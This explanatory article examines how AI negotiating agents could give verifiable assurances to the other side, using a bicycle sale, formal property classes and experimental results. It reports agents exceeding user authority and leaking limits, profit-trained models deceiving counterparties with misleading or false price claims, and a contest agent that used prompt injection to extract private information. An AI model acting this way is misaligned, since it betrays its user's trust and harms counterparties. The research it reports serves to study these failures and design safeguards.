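# Delegated negotiation by AI assistants: how their bargaining could be made predictable to the other side

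## Bargaining through an AI assistant

A negotiating agent is an AI system that bargains on behalf of its user, a person or firm that economists and lawyers call the "principal". It trades offers with the other side of the deal, the counterparty, which may be a person, a firm or another AI agent. Some agents only advise, while others can accept terms, pay and arrange delivery without asking anyone. Many run on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, so they can haggle in ordinary prose.

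Firms first used AI negotiators for narrow tasks. In 2022, Walmart's international arm began using a chatbot from the company Pactum to renegotiate 89 of its more than 100,000 supplier contracts (Eidenmüller, *Game Over*, 2024). The chatbot led suppliers through scripted menus, where a supplier could, for instance, offer a discount for early payment in return for 30, 60 or 90 days' notice before Walmart ended the contract. It reached agreement with 64% of the suppliers who took part, and Walmart reported savings averaging 1.5% of the spending under negotiation. A year later, the company Luminance had its software negotiate both sides of a confidentiality agreement and settle the text without human help.

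When both sides negotiate through AI assistants, each user depends on a program that somebody else chose, configured and can change. What could the other side be sure of about such a program, and how? Even a small sale shows the difficulty.

### A bicycle for $350

A seller has a used bicycle. A dealer will give her $300 for it, so she refuses anything less from a private buyer. The buyer can get an equally good bicycle elsewhere for $400, so will pay no more than that. Each sends an AI agent to negotiate.

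The $300 and $400 are the parties' limits, the worst terms each would accept (also called "reservation values"). Any price between them, in the range of possible agreement, leaves both people better off than no sale. The $100 between the limits is the surplus, the value that the sale creates, and the price determines how the parties divide it. At $320, the buyer gains $80 and the seller $20. If the agents fail to agree, the outcome is breakdown, and the surplus is lost. Breakdown also includes any losses that the parties then impose on each other.

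Which price should two sensible parties expect? The standard answer comes from the mathematician John Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, who laid down conditions that a reasonable outcome should meet. No other available outcome may be better for both parties. Striking out options that the parties would not have chosen anyway must leave the result unchanged. Parties in symmetrical positions must gain equally. Nash proved that these conditions single out the outcome that maximises the product of the two gains, each measured from the point of no agreement. For the bicycle, with gains counted in dollars and *p* as the price, that product is

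(400 − p)(p − 300).

If the price is 350 + d, the buyer gains 50 − d and the seller gains 50 + d. The product of these gains is 2,500 − d², which is largest when d is zero. The Nash bargaining solution is therefore $350, which gives each side $50. Nash concluded more generally that where money can serve as the common measure, both bargainers make the same money profit.

His result rests on idealised assumptions, two of which matter a good deal here. The first is that neither party can affect the other's well-being without the other's consent. Suppose instead that the buyer can respond to a failed negotiation with a malicious complaint that costs the seller $40, and that she expects him to do so. Breakdown now leaves her with $260 rather than $300, and the same formula gives a price of $330, so the buyer gains $20 without carrying out the threat.

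Nash also assumed that each party fully knows the other's preferences. In practice, limits are private, and both sides have reason to misstate them. Suppose the two agents agree to split the difference between whatever limits they declare. If the seller declares $340 instead of $300 and the buyer honestly declares $400, the price rises from $350 to $370. The buyer can likewise lower the price by understating his limit. But if the seller declares $360 and the buyer declares $340, the declared limits no longer overlap and the sale fails, even though it would have produced a $100 surplus. Eidenmüller treats this as an ordinary hazard of human negotiation, and delegating the bargaining to software does not remove the motive to misstate limits.

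### Four jobs inside one agent

To the user a negotiating agent looks like a single thing. It does at least four jobs, which can go wrong separately.

An AI assistant has to learn what its user wants. In *The Coasean Singularity*, Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues distinguish between users failing to spell out everything they care about and agents misreading what users did tell them. They expect selling to be easier than buying, because a seller mostly trades price against speed while a buyer weighs many features at once. A seller's agent needs little more than a price and a deadline. A bicycle buyer's agent has to work out how much frame size, worn brakes and a scratched fork matter to its user before it can set a limit. If it mistakenly sets that limit at $450, it can overpay even if it bargains flawlessly.

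The part of an agent that decides what to offer, what to accept and when to walk away can be called its "bargaining subroutine". It takes the user's limit, the offers so far and the time left, and returns an offer, an acceptance or an exit. It may be ten lines of code that concede $5 a round, or it may not exist separately, because one language model produces the offer in the same stream of text as everything else. In the second case, as Hadfield and Koh point out in *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), the designers cannot be sure what the system is optimising.

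The agent must also converse, turning "offer $340" into a message and a rambling reply back into a number. In doing so, it can reveal confidential information. If it mentions that its user could go up to $400, even shrewd offers will gain him nothing.

Last, the agent carries out the deal by sending the payment, booking the courier and confirming receipt. Throughout, it needs a rule for when to stop and ask the user, which Shahidi and colleagues consider one of the central design problems.

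An assurance about one of these jobs does not cover the others. A proof that the bargaining subroutine never exceeds the limit it receives is sound, but it does not help a buyer whose agent has given the subroutine the wrong limit of $450. It also matters who supplies the agent. Shahidi and colleagues distinguish agents that users bring with them from agents that a platform lends out, and warn that the latter may steer deals in the platform's interest. A marketplace that lent an agent to both parties in the bicycle sale could have access to both their limits.

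### Why the counterparty cares

Early in the bargaining, the buyer has to decide how much to disclose. If he reveals that he would pay $400, a seller's agent that splits the surplus will settle at $350, while one built to exploit the information will hold out for $399. Eidenmüller cites results from contract and game theory in which the better-informed player takes almost the whole surplus. So a careful buyer keeps quiet, even about facts whose disclosure would help both sides. For example, the seller might take $20 off for collection today, and the buyer might be free today, but saying so could show an eagerness that hints at his limit. He can safely disclose such facts only if he has grounds to predict how the seller's agent will use them.

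The seller also needs to know how firmly an acceptance commits the buyer. When the buyer's agent agrees to $350, the seller takes down the listing and turns other people away, which is a mistake if the buyer is likely to back out. *Buyer Commitment in Bilateral Bargaining* (2026) examines a Japanese online marketplace where buyers go on searching while they bargain and sometimes back out after agreeing. It notes that eBay addressed this problem with a feature that charges the buyer automatically once a seller accepts his offer. AI agents could make the problem worse. Shahidi and colleagues observe that agents are limited by computing power rather than time, so one agent can run many negotiations at once. An agent could accept offers from ten sellers for a buyer who wants one bicycle. Binding buyers can also hurt them, since the marketplace study finds that they lose when they can no longer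 search during bargaining, partly because list prices rise.

The counterparty may also have to spend money before the other side performs. Suppose the buyer asks for a child-seat mount that nobody else would want, and the seller, relying on the agreed $350, pays $25 to fit it. The buyer's agent then reopens the price and offers $310. The seller does better to accept than to go back to the dealer at $300, but after paying for the mount she is left with $285, less than if she had sold to the dealer at the start. Economists call this hold-up. A seller who expects it will not fit the mount, so even a buyer who would have paid the agreed price goes without it.

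### Faces, reputation and honour

People have long managed these risks by watching each other, asking around and relying on a sense of honour. These methods all carry over poorly to software.

A seller who meets a buyer in person can see him hesitate. Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue in *Dissociative Identity* that human deception leaks through bodily and behavioural cues and that an agent's does not. They also call an agent's deception computationally indistinguishable from real cooperation, but the experiments they cite do not support so strong a claim. Even without that claim, a seller who reads "$340 is the most I can do" cannot tell from the wording whether it is true.

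Online marketplaces rely on reputation, which makes it look more promising. According to Hu and colleagues, however, a rating attaches to a name, while an agent's behaviour depends on the model, instructions, tools and stored memory currently behind that name. An operator can replace any of these overnight and keep the rating, abandon a damaged name and start again, or copy a well-behaved agent and alter the copy. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) describes how whoever controls an agent can profit by building up a good record, exploiting it in one large betrayal and re-entering the market under a new identity. If a new identity is cheap enough, the threat of a bad rating may not restrain anyone.

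Ratings are also easy to fake. ERC-8004, a proposed standard for open registries in which AI agents can rate one another, has been live on the Ethereum blockchain since January 2026. *AgentValve* (2026) reports measurements by Xiong and colleagues showing that ERC-8004 reputation scores can be manipulated cheaply, with a median fee of about five and a half cents for submitting a record on Ethereum. At that rate, twenty glowing reviews cost $1.10.

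*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) takes the opposing view that trust and reputation are the foundation on which delegation among AI agents can grow. In its scheme, an agent's reputation is a portfolio of signed credentials, each tied to a particular kind of task, and agents with low standing face caps on the value of their transactions. Hu and colleagues concede that large deposits could make fake identities uneconomical, but they think the protection would then come from the deposit rather than from reputation. Their criticism is strongest against ratings attached to the agent itself. Much of it does not apply to a record tied to the user, because a verified person or an established firm cannot change names in seconds. But a seller's record of shipping parcels on time does little to help a buyer predict how the seller's newly installed agent will bargain. Tying a record to the user also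 requires a reliable link between agent and user, and Hadfield and Koh say the identity and registration systems that would establish this link are still missing.

A sense of honour also helps people keep their word, since a person who breaks a promise usually feels bad about it and remembers. A language model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, stay the same while it is in use, so breaking a promise does not change them. Hu and colleagues imagine writing into an agent's working text that it has been punished. The agent may well produce remorseful sentences, but the lesson is lost when that text is cleared. The user still has a sense of honour, but may not know what the agent promised.

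### Six approaches

Such agents are still attractive because they could lower the cost of reaching agreement. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier builds on the economist Ronald Coase's point that many mutually beneficial deals never happen because it costs too much to find the other party, negotiate and enforce the terms. Krier expects AI agents to cut those costs so far that neighbours could bargain over noise or traffic. He would still rely on courts to enforce payment when someone agrees to pay and then refuses. Shahidi and colleagues also expect a sharp fall in the cost of learning prices, negotiating terms, writing contracts and monitoring compliance, but they leave the net effect on welfare open. Eidenmüller doubts that the gains will be shared evenly. He expects large businesses to take most of the surplus because they have better data and tools.

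Software also allows assurances that no human negotiator could give, because others can copy it, run it repeatedly and sometimes read it. Six approaches to securing a counterparty's trust are available.

- Testing puts the agent through many trial negotiations and uses its record there to predict what it will do in the next one.
- A small, provable program takes over the decisions about offers, and its short code allows a mathematical proof that, for example, it never accepts a price above the limit it was given.
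- Programs that read each other inspect the counterparty's code before they act, so that each can make its cooperation depend on what the other would do.
- Enforcement from outside the agent leaves the agent as it is and has a marketplace or payment service block anything beyond the user's authorisation, such as a payment of more than $400.
- Proof of what ran uses special hardware or cryptography to show the counterparty which program produced the offers.
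- Law and liability make the user, or the company that supplied the agent, answer in court for what the agent agreed to and for the harm it did.

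## What a counterparty would want guaranteed

The six approaches secure different promises, so their usefulness depends on which promise the counterparty needs. An "assurance property" is a precise statement about an agent's behaviour that someone could have grounds to rely on. For example, "The buyer's agent never asks for a lower price after accepting one" qualifies because two people with the full record would agree on whether it was true, whereas "The buyer's agent bargains fairly" is too vague.

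A true statement does not help the seller if she has no reason to believe it. The Effective Altruism Foundation, in its research agenda on cooperation and conflict among advanced AI systems, uses the word "credibility" for whether one agent has reason to believe that another will do what it says. A seller who thinks ahead may ignore the buyer's threat to file a malicious complaint if the talks fail, because by then filing it would take him an hour and gain him nothing. A promise not to reopen the price after she has fitted the child-seat mount can fail in the same way, because by then he would gain by reopening it. Even an honest party may lack credibility until it has kept its word over many deals, or has made breaking its word impossible or harmful to itself.

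### Seven properties

An agent keeps to its *authority* if it agrees only to what its user authorised. Liu (2026), in *Faithful Delegates?*, tests AI negotiators against duties that human agents owe under agency law, and gives each simulated user two thresholds. The bicycle buyer might likewise let his agent accept any price up to $370 on its own but require it to ask him about prices between $370 and $400. Accepting $380 without asking would then be unauthorised, even if he would have said yes. Authority can also shrink during the talks. When Liu's simulated users tightened their limits midway, 13% of the agreements that followed met the old limit but not the new one. The buyer wants his agent to keep to its authority so that he does not overpay, and the seller wants this so that he cannot later disown the deal. She could check the agent's authority against a mandate, the signed record of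 what the buyer authorised, but seeing all of it would also show her his limit.

*Performance* means that both sides carry out the deal. The buyer pays $350 and the seller hands over the bicycle on the agreed day. Each wants this guarantee from the other but is less keen to give it. The buyer, for example, would like a way out if the frame turns out to be cracked. Performance also depends on the buyer and seller themselves, because an agent cannot make the seller hand over the bicycle.

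A user may announce how his agent bargains, for instance that it concedes $5 a round. The counterparty then wants the agent to follow this *declared rule*. The user benefits too if it does, because the counterparty can safely disclose more. The rule doesn't have to determine every move. Albayaydh and Zhao (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, place a checker between two agents to enforce requirements such as taking turns and keeping to a deadline fixed at the start, but let each agent decide how much to concede.

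*Truthfulness* covers factual statements, such as "the frame has never been repaired" or "another buyer has offered $340". The counterparty wants this guarantee most, but an honest seller wants it too, because without it buyers will discount her agent's claims as if she were lying. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, describe an AI seller with a limit of $1.29 that presents $1.95 as a "fair price". The phrase is misleading but might pass a test of factual accuracy, because fairness is partly a matter of opinion. They also found, in several training set-ups, that training models to gain more from bargaining made them deceptive. An agent may also repeat a falsehood that its user told it, so it is easier to promise that the agent asserts only what its records support than that everything it asserts is true.

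*Confidentiality* means that an agent neither uses nor passes on what someone told it in confidence. The buyer wants his own agent to keep his $400 limit from the seller, and as a counterparty he also wants the seller's agent not to exploit what he confides to it, such as that he is free to collect the bicycle today. An agent can stay within its user's limit and still reveal it. Of the 17 freely downloadable models Liu tested, 16 told the other side their user's limit more often than they broke it. Liu's scripted counterparty responds to a disclosed limit by offering exactly that figure and refusing to change it, which would leave the buyer paying $400. Liu notes, however, that today's AI counterparties often fail to exploit a limit they know.

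Both sides usually want *termination*, meaning that the negotiation ends in a deal or an exit, though a buyer may want to keep the seller waiting while he looks elsewhere. A negotiation can also stall by accident. *Formalizing the Safety, Security, and Functional Properties of Agentic AI Systems* (Allegrini, Shreekumar and Celik, 2025) describes circular delegation, in which one agent hands a task to a second, which hands it back, and the cycle never ends. A buyer's agent that asked an inspection service about the frame could get stuck this way if the service's agent referred the question back.

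The last property is that a guarantee holds for the *current version* of the agent. Albayaydh and Zhao warn that swapping the underlying language model can change how an agent bargains with no visible sign in the messaging system. Both the counterparty and a user whose agent comes from someone else want this property. Attestation, which is signed evidence from a device about which software it is running, is relevant only to this property. Without it, the reasons to believe the other six properties hold may apply to a program that is no longer in use.

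### What a single record can show

Computer scientists classify properties of programs by the evidence that could refute them. In *Defining Liveness*, Alpern and Schneider (1985) treat a run of a program as an endless sequence of states, in which a stopped program repeats its last state. A *safety property* says that something bad never happens. If a run violates it, the violation occurs at an identifiable point, and nothing that follows can undo it. For example, if the buyer's agent exceeds its authority by accepting $420, nothing it does later can change that.

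A *liveness property* is a guarantee that something good eventually happens. No finite record can prove that it was violated, because the good thing could still happen later. If the buyer has promised to pay "eventually" and hasn't paid after three days, he might still pay on the fourth.

A promise to pay is of little use to a seller unless it has a deadline. "Pays by six on Saturday" is a safety property, because at one minute past six the record will show whether the buyer has paid. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) likewise notes that a maximum response time for each run is a safety property. Excluding bad acts is not enough, since an agent that never replies also never exceeds its authority. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property of single runs combines a safety part with a liveness part. For example, "The seller keeps the bicycle off the market until the buyer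 pays, and the buyer does pay" combines a ban on relisting it early with a requirement that the money arrives.

Safety and liveness properties also need different proofs. To prove a safety property, one shows that a condition holds at the start and that every step preserves it. To prove a liveness property, one looks for a quantity that falls at each step and cannot fall forever. Suppose the seller's agent opens at $400 and the buyer's at $300, and each round must either narrow the gap by at least $5 or end the talks. The $100 gap can shrink at most 20 times, so the talks end within about 20 rounds, whatever else the agents do.

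A "record" here includes everything relevant to the property, which may be more than the counterparty sees. The acceptance at $420 looks normal to a seller who does not know the buyer's limit, and a lie about the frame can be detected only by comparing it with the facts. So detecting a breach may require more access than the seller has, even if the breach is detectable in principle.

### What takes several records

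Confidentiality is harder to check, because an agent can leak a secret without sending any message that looks wrong. Suppose a buyer's agent starts at $300 and moves towards its user's limit in five equal steps. With a limit of $400 it offers $320, then $340. With a limit of $360 it offers $312, then $324. Neither transcript looks suspicious on its own, but comparing them shows that the offers depend on the limit. A seller who knows the rule can calculate the limit from the first offer, since five steps of $20 from $300 lead to $400. If the buyer proves to her that his agent follows this rule, he has in effect told her his limit.

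Clarkson and Schneider use the term *hyperproperty* for a property of the whole set of runs a system can produce. One example is the requirement that an agent buying a bicycle send the same messages whatever the buyer's limit is, as long as the seller's messages stay the same. Showing that the agent violates this requirement takes two runs with different limits. A tester with a copy of the agent can do both runs, but the seller sees only her own negotiation.

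No agent can fully hide its user's limit and also make good deals. Suppose the seller makes a final offer of $380. An agent with a limit of $360 must refuse. An agent with a limit of $400 can accept, which reveals to the seller that the limit is at least $380, or it can keep the limit hidden by refusing, which costs its user a $20 gain. If the limit could be anything from $300 to $400, an agent whose replies never depended on it could not safely accept any price above $300.

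A workable promise is that a buyer's agent will send the same messages whether its limit is $400 or $360, until a final offer forces a difference. Agreement at $350 then shows only that the limit is at least $350. The offer has to be final because if the agent accepted the first price within its limit, a seller who came down from $450 in steps of $10 would find that limit to within $10 and take most of the surplus.

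Rani (2026), in *Behavioral Privacy Leakage in Agentic Negotiation*, makes offers nearly indistinguishable by adding random noise. Rani's example is an insurance customer with a secret budget of $3,000 whose agent offers $2,600, $2,850 and $2,950. Encrypting the budget does not help her, because the shrinking steps point to it. Rani borrows a standard from statistics called differential privacy. Write θ and θ′ for two nearby limits and M(θ) for the random sequence of offers that an agent with limit θ makes. For every set S of possible sequences, the standard requires

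Pr[M(θ) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(θ′) ∈ S] + δ.

When ε and δ are small, the other side can learn little from the offers about which of the two limits produced them. In 3,000 simulated negotiations, prediction software estimated the limit to within 5% of the possible range about 83% of the time without noise and 32% to 40% of the time with it. Noise also reduced the share of negotiations that reached agreement from 97% to 90%.

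The measured drop is better evidence than the formal guarantee. By Rani's formula, the noise in the main experiment gives an ε of at least 4 per round, or 12 over three rounds. The guarantee would therefore allow a sequence of offers to be e^12, or about 160,000, times likelier under one limit than under a nearby one. Rani acknowledges that the total can be large and relies on the simulations for practical support.

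An update that looks harmless can also break secrecy. Clarkson and Schneider imagine a program that freely chooses to output 0, 1 or a secret bit. Its possible outputs are the same whatever the secret is. A new version that always outputs the secret does only what the old one could have done, but it reveals the secret. Removing behaviours from an agent never breaks a property that each run satisfies on its own, but it can break this kind of secrecy. A company therefore cannot assume that a more restricted version of its agent keeps every old guarantee.

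The seven properties sort as follows.

| Property | Logical kind | What would show a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Safety | One acceptance, compared with what the user authorised |
| Performance | Liveness; safety once there is a deadline | The deadline passes without payment or delivery |
| Declared rule | Safety for a fixed rule; a hyperproperty for a rule about averages across negotiations | One forbidden move, or a pattern over many negotiations |
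| Truthfulness | Safety | One false statement, compared with the facts |
| Confidentiality | Safety for a ban on stating the secret; a hyperproperty for indirect leaks | The secret in a message, or two runs that differ when only the secret changes |
| Termination | Liveness; safety once there is a deadline | Talks continue past the deadline |
| Current version | Safety | A record of different software running |

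### Outcomes, procedures and excluded acts

A counterparty might want to predict the outcome ("we will settle at $350") or the procedure ("your agent will concede $5 a round"), or only to rule out certain acts ("your agent will not reopen the price").

She can know one of these without knowing the others. Albayaydh and Zhao tested two small language models in thirty auctions each. The highest bidder won and paid the second-highest bid, so each bidder did best by bidding exactly what the item was worth to it. With values of 40, 65 and 90, the bidder at 90 should win and pay 65. The right bidder won every time, but one model's winning bid matched its true value in all thirty auctions, while the other's matched in only one and ranged from 75 to 100. The evidence is modest, and many of the inexact bids were close, but it shows that the winner can be predictable even when the procedure is not.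 A predictable procedure can also leave the price unpredictable. If two agents provably split the difference between declared limits, neither user can predict the price without knowing what the other will declare.

Usually the counterparty needs only the exclusions, which guarantee what the agent will not do. The seller, for example, is deciding whether to spend $25 on the child-seat mount. If the buyer's agent cannot reopen the $350 price and must pay by Saturday, she ends up with $325, which beats the dealer's $300. How the agent arrived at $350 does not affect her decision. Bans on exceeding authority and on accepting offers from ten sellers for one bicycle would remove the other risks of taking down her listing. Exclusions are also better for the buyer than full predictability, because he can still bargain hard and need not reveal his limit. Many exclusions are also safety properties,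 so one record can prove a breach.

An agent can reach an agreement without staying within such bounds. In Liu's tests, 48% of the deals involved at least one breach of the user's limit, authority or confidences. Liu tested open models of up to 120 billion parameters, so the figure may not apply to the strongest commercial systems. With one of these models, Liu also tried a simple code guard on binding steps. It prevented nearly all unauthorised agreements but did nothing to stop disclosures, because it did not read the messages.

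A list of forbidden acts may omit something. For example, a buyer's agent that cannot reopen the price might falsely claim the item is scratched and demand a partial refund. A seller who must reveal, before bargaining starts, the lowest price she would accept also needs to know how the other agent will use it, which is closer to predicting that agent's procedure. A firm that buys from hundreds of suppliers may care about average prices, which no such list controls. For a single sale, though, a short list of exclusions with a deadline covers most of what the seller could lose.

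### What every guarantee depends on

Every guarantee needs a specification, which states what the agent must do. Alpern and Schneider thought it naive to hope for a proof that a formal definition captures an informal idea. Liu ran into this problem when an early rule counted an agent as disclosing its limit for merely repeating an offer that the other side had made at that figure, and had to change the rule. Users' instructions are often incomplete as well, and the shared standards through which agents exchange messages and use tools do not supply what is missing. *AgentRFC* (2026) examines four of these standards and finds that only the security of the connection is consistently well specified.

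A guarantee also needs assumptions about the agent's environment and what the other side can do. Rani's proof covers an observer who watches the offers without taking part, but a real seller can choose her offers to probe for the limit. The proof also assumes that the agent caps its offers at a public figure. In the experiments, the cap was the secret limit itself, so an observer could learn something from where the offers stopped. Connecting two systems can break assumptions too. *AgentRFC* describes a malicious instruction that enters through a standard for using tools and widens the authority that an agent delegates through another standard.

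A person or a program then has to check whether the agent followed the specification, and that check can be wrong. Albayaydh and Zhao reread three negotiations that their software had marked as failures and found that two had ended in agreement. In one, the agent had written "ACCEPT" on the same line as the terms instead of on its own line. In a live sale, misclassifying an agreement this way could let a buyer back out of a deal.

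Finally, the counterparty has to trust the checker. The seller probably cannot examine a mathematical proof, and she may doubt an inspector whom the buyer pays. She also needs reason to believe that the checked program controls what the assistant does. The Effective Altruism Foundation calls the possible mismatch between program and action a "credibility gap" and illustrates it with two robots that show each other their code and then each press a button. The code doesn't prove that a robot presses the button its program chose. In the bicycle sale, a verified bargaining subroutine could return "pay $350" while the software around it sends $310.

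## The case for testing: how AI assistants bargain in experiments

A trial negotiation tests the whole assistant, so it would expose an agent whose bargaining subroutine returns "pay $350" while the software around it sends $310. This is the main advantage of trusting a negotiator based on its measured record. The tester doesn't need access to the code or a theory of why a language model writes what it writes. She lets the agent bargain many times and counts how often it breaks an agreement.

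Employers also hire human negotiators on their records, but an AI agent can build a far better record because copies of it can run through thousands of negotiations overnight. A copy can even repeat the same negotiation with a different limit and no memory of the first attempt, which no person can do.

The counterparty may also need less certainty than a proof would give her. For the sale of a used bicycle, a decent record of keeping agreements is enough. Compared with selling to the dealer, the seller who fits the child-seat mount gains $25 if the buyer's agent keeps to $350 and loses $15 if it bargains her down to $310. Fitting the mount therefore pays on average as long as the agent reopens fewer than 62.5% of such deals, and a breach rate of 1% would cost her an average of 40 cents a sale.

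### Agents that traded real belongings

Most experiments use imaginary goods. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes an exception, a week-long market among 69 of the company's employees. In December 2025, each employee spent less than ten minutes telling Claude, Anthropic's AI model, what they wanted to sell or buy, at what prices, and in what style to bargain. Their answers became the instructions for a personal agent with $100 to spend. The agents posted listings and haggled in ordinary prose on the office messaging system, and they closed deals without checking with anyone. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, and the employees then handed over the goods in person.

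Anthropic secretly ran three copies of the market alongside the real one. In two of the four markets, every agent ran on Claude Opus 4.5, the company's strongest model at the time. In the other two, each employee's agent had an even chance of running on Opus or on Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model. The same people and belongings therefore appeared under different models, which doesn't happen in an ordinary market.

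Employees with Opus agents closed about two more deals each than those with Haiku agents. Across all 782 deals in the four markets, Anthropic estimates that an Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. In one case, the same buyer bought the same broken folding bicycle for $65 from an Opus agent and for $38 from a Haiku agent. Yet when participants rated the fairness of deals from 1 to 7, with 4 meaning fair to both sides, Opus deals averaged 4.05 and Haiku deals 4.06. A record based on users' ratings would have missed the price gap, so a useful record has to include prices.

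Instructions mattered much less. Items from sellers who had asked for aggressive bargaining sold for about $6 more, but those sellers had also set higher asking prices. After Anthropic adjusted for asking price, the difference shrank to about $1, too small to distinguish from chance. Buyers who had asked for aggressive bargaining paid no less than other buyers.

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) repeated the exercise with books in six offices. It had 201 participants, according to the French technology site Clubic. Each participant chatted briefly with Claude about their reading and separately ranked ten books. The agent's ranking agreed with the participant's on 61% of pairs of books, compared with 50% for guessing. Anthropic found that the trading itself went well, and that the market fell short mostly because agents knew too little about their users.

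The company then reran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. According to Clubic, half the agents had instructions to be "ruthless", while the other half also had to make sure everyone went home with a book. The cooperative agents accepted a lower-ranked book twice as often. But being ruthless gained an agent only 0.02 points, compared with 0.12 for running on Opus rather than Haiku. The points come from Claude's ranking of the books, so they measure how well agents pursued what they thought their users wanted, which was not always what the users actually wanted.

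If these findings hold generally, they strengthen the case for testing. A seller cannot see what the buyer has told his agent, but she may be able to find out which model it runs on, and a published record for that model would then predict most of what she needs to know. However, the participants in both markets were colleagues who had volunteered, and Anthropic acknowledges that it did not make the first market especially competitive.

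### How far instructions change the record

People who are trying to win write more effective instructions than people chatting casually about their belongings. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition run from MIT that recruited 253 people from more than 50 countries to write instructions for negotiating agents. All the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, so differences between them came from the instructions. Each agent negotiated with every other over the sale of a chair, a lease and a job offer, for a total of about 120,000 negotiations. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) cites a later count of 182,812 negotiations and 286 entrants.

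Vaccaro and colleagues had another model score each set of instructions for warmth, meaning friendliness and sympathy for the other side's needs. Warm agents reached agreement more often. In the lease and job negotiations, where the parties could trade one issue against another, they also earned more overall because fewer of their negotiations broke down. Among negotiations that ended in a deal, however, warm agents did worse for themselves and dominant agents did better. The AI agents on the other side rated the experience of dealing with warm agents more highly, and their ratings correlated moderately with those of human opponents.

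The winning agent combined preparation taught in negotiation courses with techniques specific to language models. Clubic reports that one of the most effective agents hid instructions in its messages to push the opposing model to reveal private information. This technique, called prompt injection, works because a language model reads its user's instructions and the other side's messages as one stream of text. An agent can therefore build an excellent price record by attacking its counterparties, and a seller who looked only at that record could choose to deal with an agent that would attack it too.

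Liang and Xu provide stronger evidence that a setting in the instructions can matter more than the choice of model. They had nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba negotiate 9,840 supply contracts. The buyer knew how much demand to expect, the seller did not, and the two had to agree on a quantity and a payment. The instructions told both agents how much each side's gains would shrink with each further round. These figures explained 90% of the variation that the experiment was designed to produce in how the agents divided the surplus.

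That does not make the models erratic, since standard bargaining theory also predicts that the side with less to lose from delay gets more. The theory probably also explains why Anthropic's results look so different, because "ruthless" describes a manner, while a patience figure changes how much an agent loses by refusing an offer. But a firm can tell its agent to act more patient than the firm is, and Liang and Xu recommend treating this as a deliberate choice. The seller would then need a record of how the model bargains under that setting, which she can't see.

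A model's results also depend on its opponent. When both sides ran on models from the same company, the buyer got an average of 40% of the surplus with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's Qwen. But Google's flagship took 67% when buying from other companies' models. In pairings between companies, swapping the buyer and seller roles changed the split by 7 to 18 percentage points. Testing an agent only against copies of itself, which is the cheapest method, can therefore give a misleading forecast.

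### Good averages that hide bad deals

In Liang and Xu's experiment, language models reached a deal in 98.9% of negotiations, and the deals captured 95.4% of the available surplus before any discount for delay. But the models were slow, taking about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the game-theoretic benchmark. If the surplus is discounted for delay, the extra rounds destroy between 21% and 34% of it, depending on how patient the parties are.

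The averages from the same experiment hide some bad deals. In the weakest group of models, 19.2% of negotiations ended in a contract that lost money for one of the parties, as if the bicycle seller had accepted $280 when the dealer was offering $300. The rate was 0.6% for the middle group and 0.0% for the strongest. Liang and Xu deliberately left out the approval steps and cost checks that surround commercial systems, so these figures are for the models alone. They conclude that a firm using a weaker model needs an automatic profit check on every deal.

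Equal scores can also come from very different conduct. Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, had 216 people trade coloured chips in groups of three. A blue chip might be worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, and players knew only their own values. The researchers then gave the same starting positions to language models and to a purpose-built statistical program. The program listed the values the other players might place on the chips, removed any that were inconsistent with the trades those players accepted or refused, and proposed the trade with the highest expected gain.

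In the version with three colours, people achieved 59% of the greatest possible gain and language models 62%. The program achieved between 74% and 80% across the versions, which hints that explicit rules can handle offers well. People proposed trades that looked fair, but other players often refused them. GPT-4o made cautious offers that gave the others a good deal and were usually accepted. The program made selfish offers and put up with frequent refusals. People and language models therefore bargained differently despite their similar scores. The experiment never mixed the groups, so it cannot show how a person would fare against a cautious model or a selfish program.

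### Measuring honesty

*Used Car Salesbots?* tested whether models exploit what they know. Each of five models bargained with a copy of itself 320 times over ten cheap goods, such as a kilogram of rice. In each round, both sides named a price and sent a message, and once the buyer's price reached the seller's, the sale was made at the midpoint. In some trials one side knew the other's limit, and in others neither did.

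When Claude Sonnet 4.6 bargained on both sides, buyers who did not know the seller's limit took 70% of the surplus from sellers who knew the buyer's limit. With GPT-5.5, they took 59%. Theory predicts instead that the better-informed side will take most of the surplus. The uninformed agent opened with an ambitious price, and the informed agent drifted towards it. On this evidence, a buyer whose agent reveals his $400 limit to one of these models loses much less than he might fear.

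The informed agents were trying to mislead, however. A judge model that could see both sides' limits scored their honesty from 0 for outright lies to 4 for complete openness, with 2 for keeping quiet without misleading. When only one side knew the other's limit, the informed agents averaged between 1.0 and 1.3 for all five models, which usually meant statements that were misleading but technically true. Some went further, such as a seller running on Claude Opus 4.7 that claimed its lowest acceptable price was about $1 above its true limit. The judge, GPT-5.2, was also one of the five models tested, so the exact scores deserve some caution.

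Training for profit made the models better at bargaining but less honest. The researchers trained a small open model, Qwen3-8B, by rewarding it for the share of the surplus it won. Trained buyers moved prices in their favour by about 45% of the surplus. Trained sellers moved them by 35% or 47%, depending on the training method. With the method that produced the 47% shift, the average price exceeded the buyer's limit, so the untrained buyers lost money on average. Honesty scores fell by up to 0.72 points.

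When the researchers trained the buyer and seller together, the messages stayed bland while the offers moved past what the other side could afford. A tester who read the messages for signs of aggression would have found none. The pair also closed fewer deals, losing up to 14% of the surplus in some conditions. A good record for a publicly available model is therefore weak evidence of how a version that a company has since tuned for profit will behave.

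### Checking an agent's duties without an AI judge

A judge model can misread a conversation or have the same weaknesses as the model it is judging. Liu avoided these problems in SovereignNegotiation-Bench, the test behind *Faithful Delegates?*, by designing negotiations that an ordinary program can mark. The test contains 252 situations, including refunds, medical bills and deposits, and runs each with seven different tactics by the other side. On every turn, the agent must send a message and choose one action from a fixed list that includes proposing, accepting, asking the user and ending the talks. The program can then compare each acceptance with the user's current limit and the approvals the user has given.

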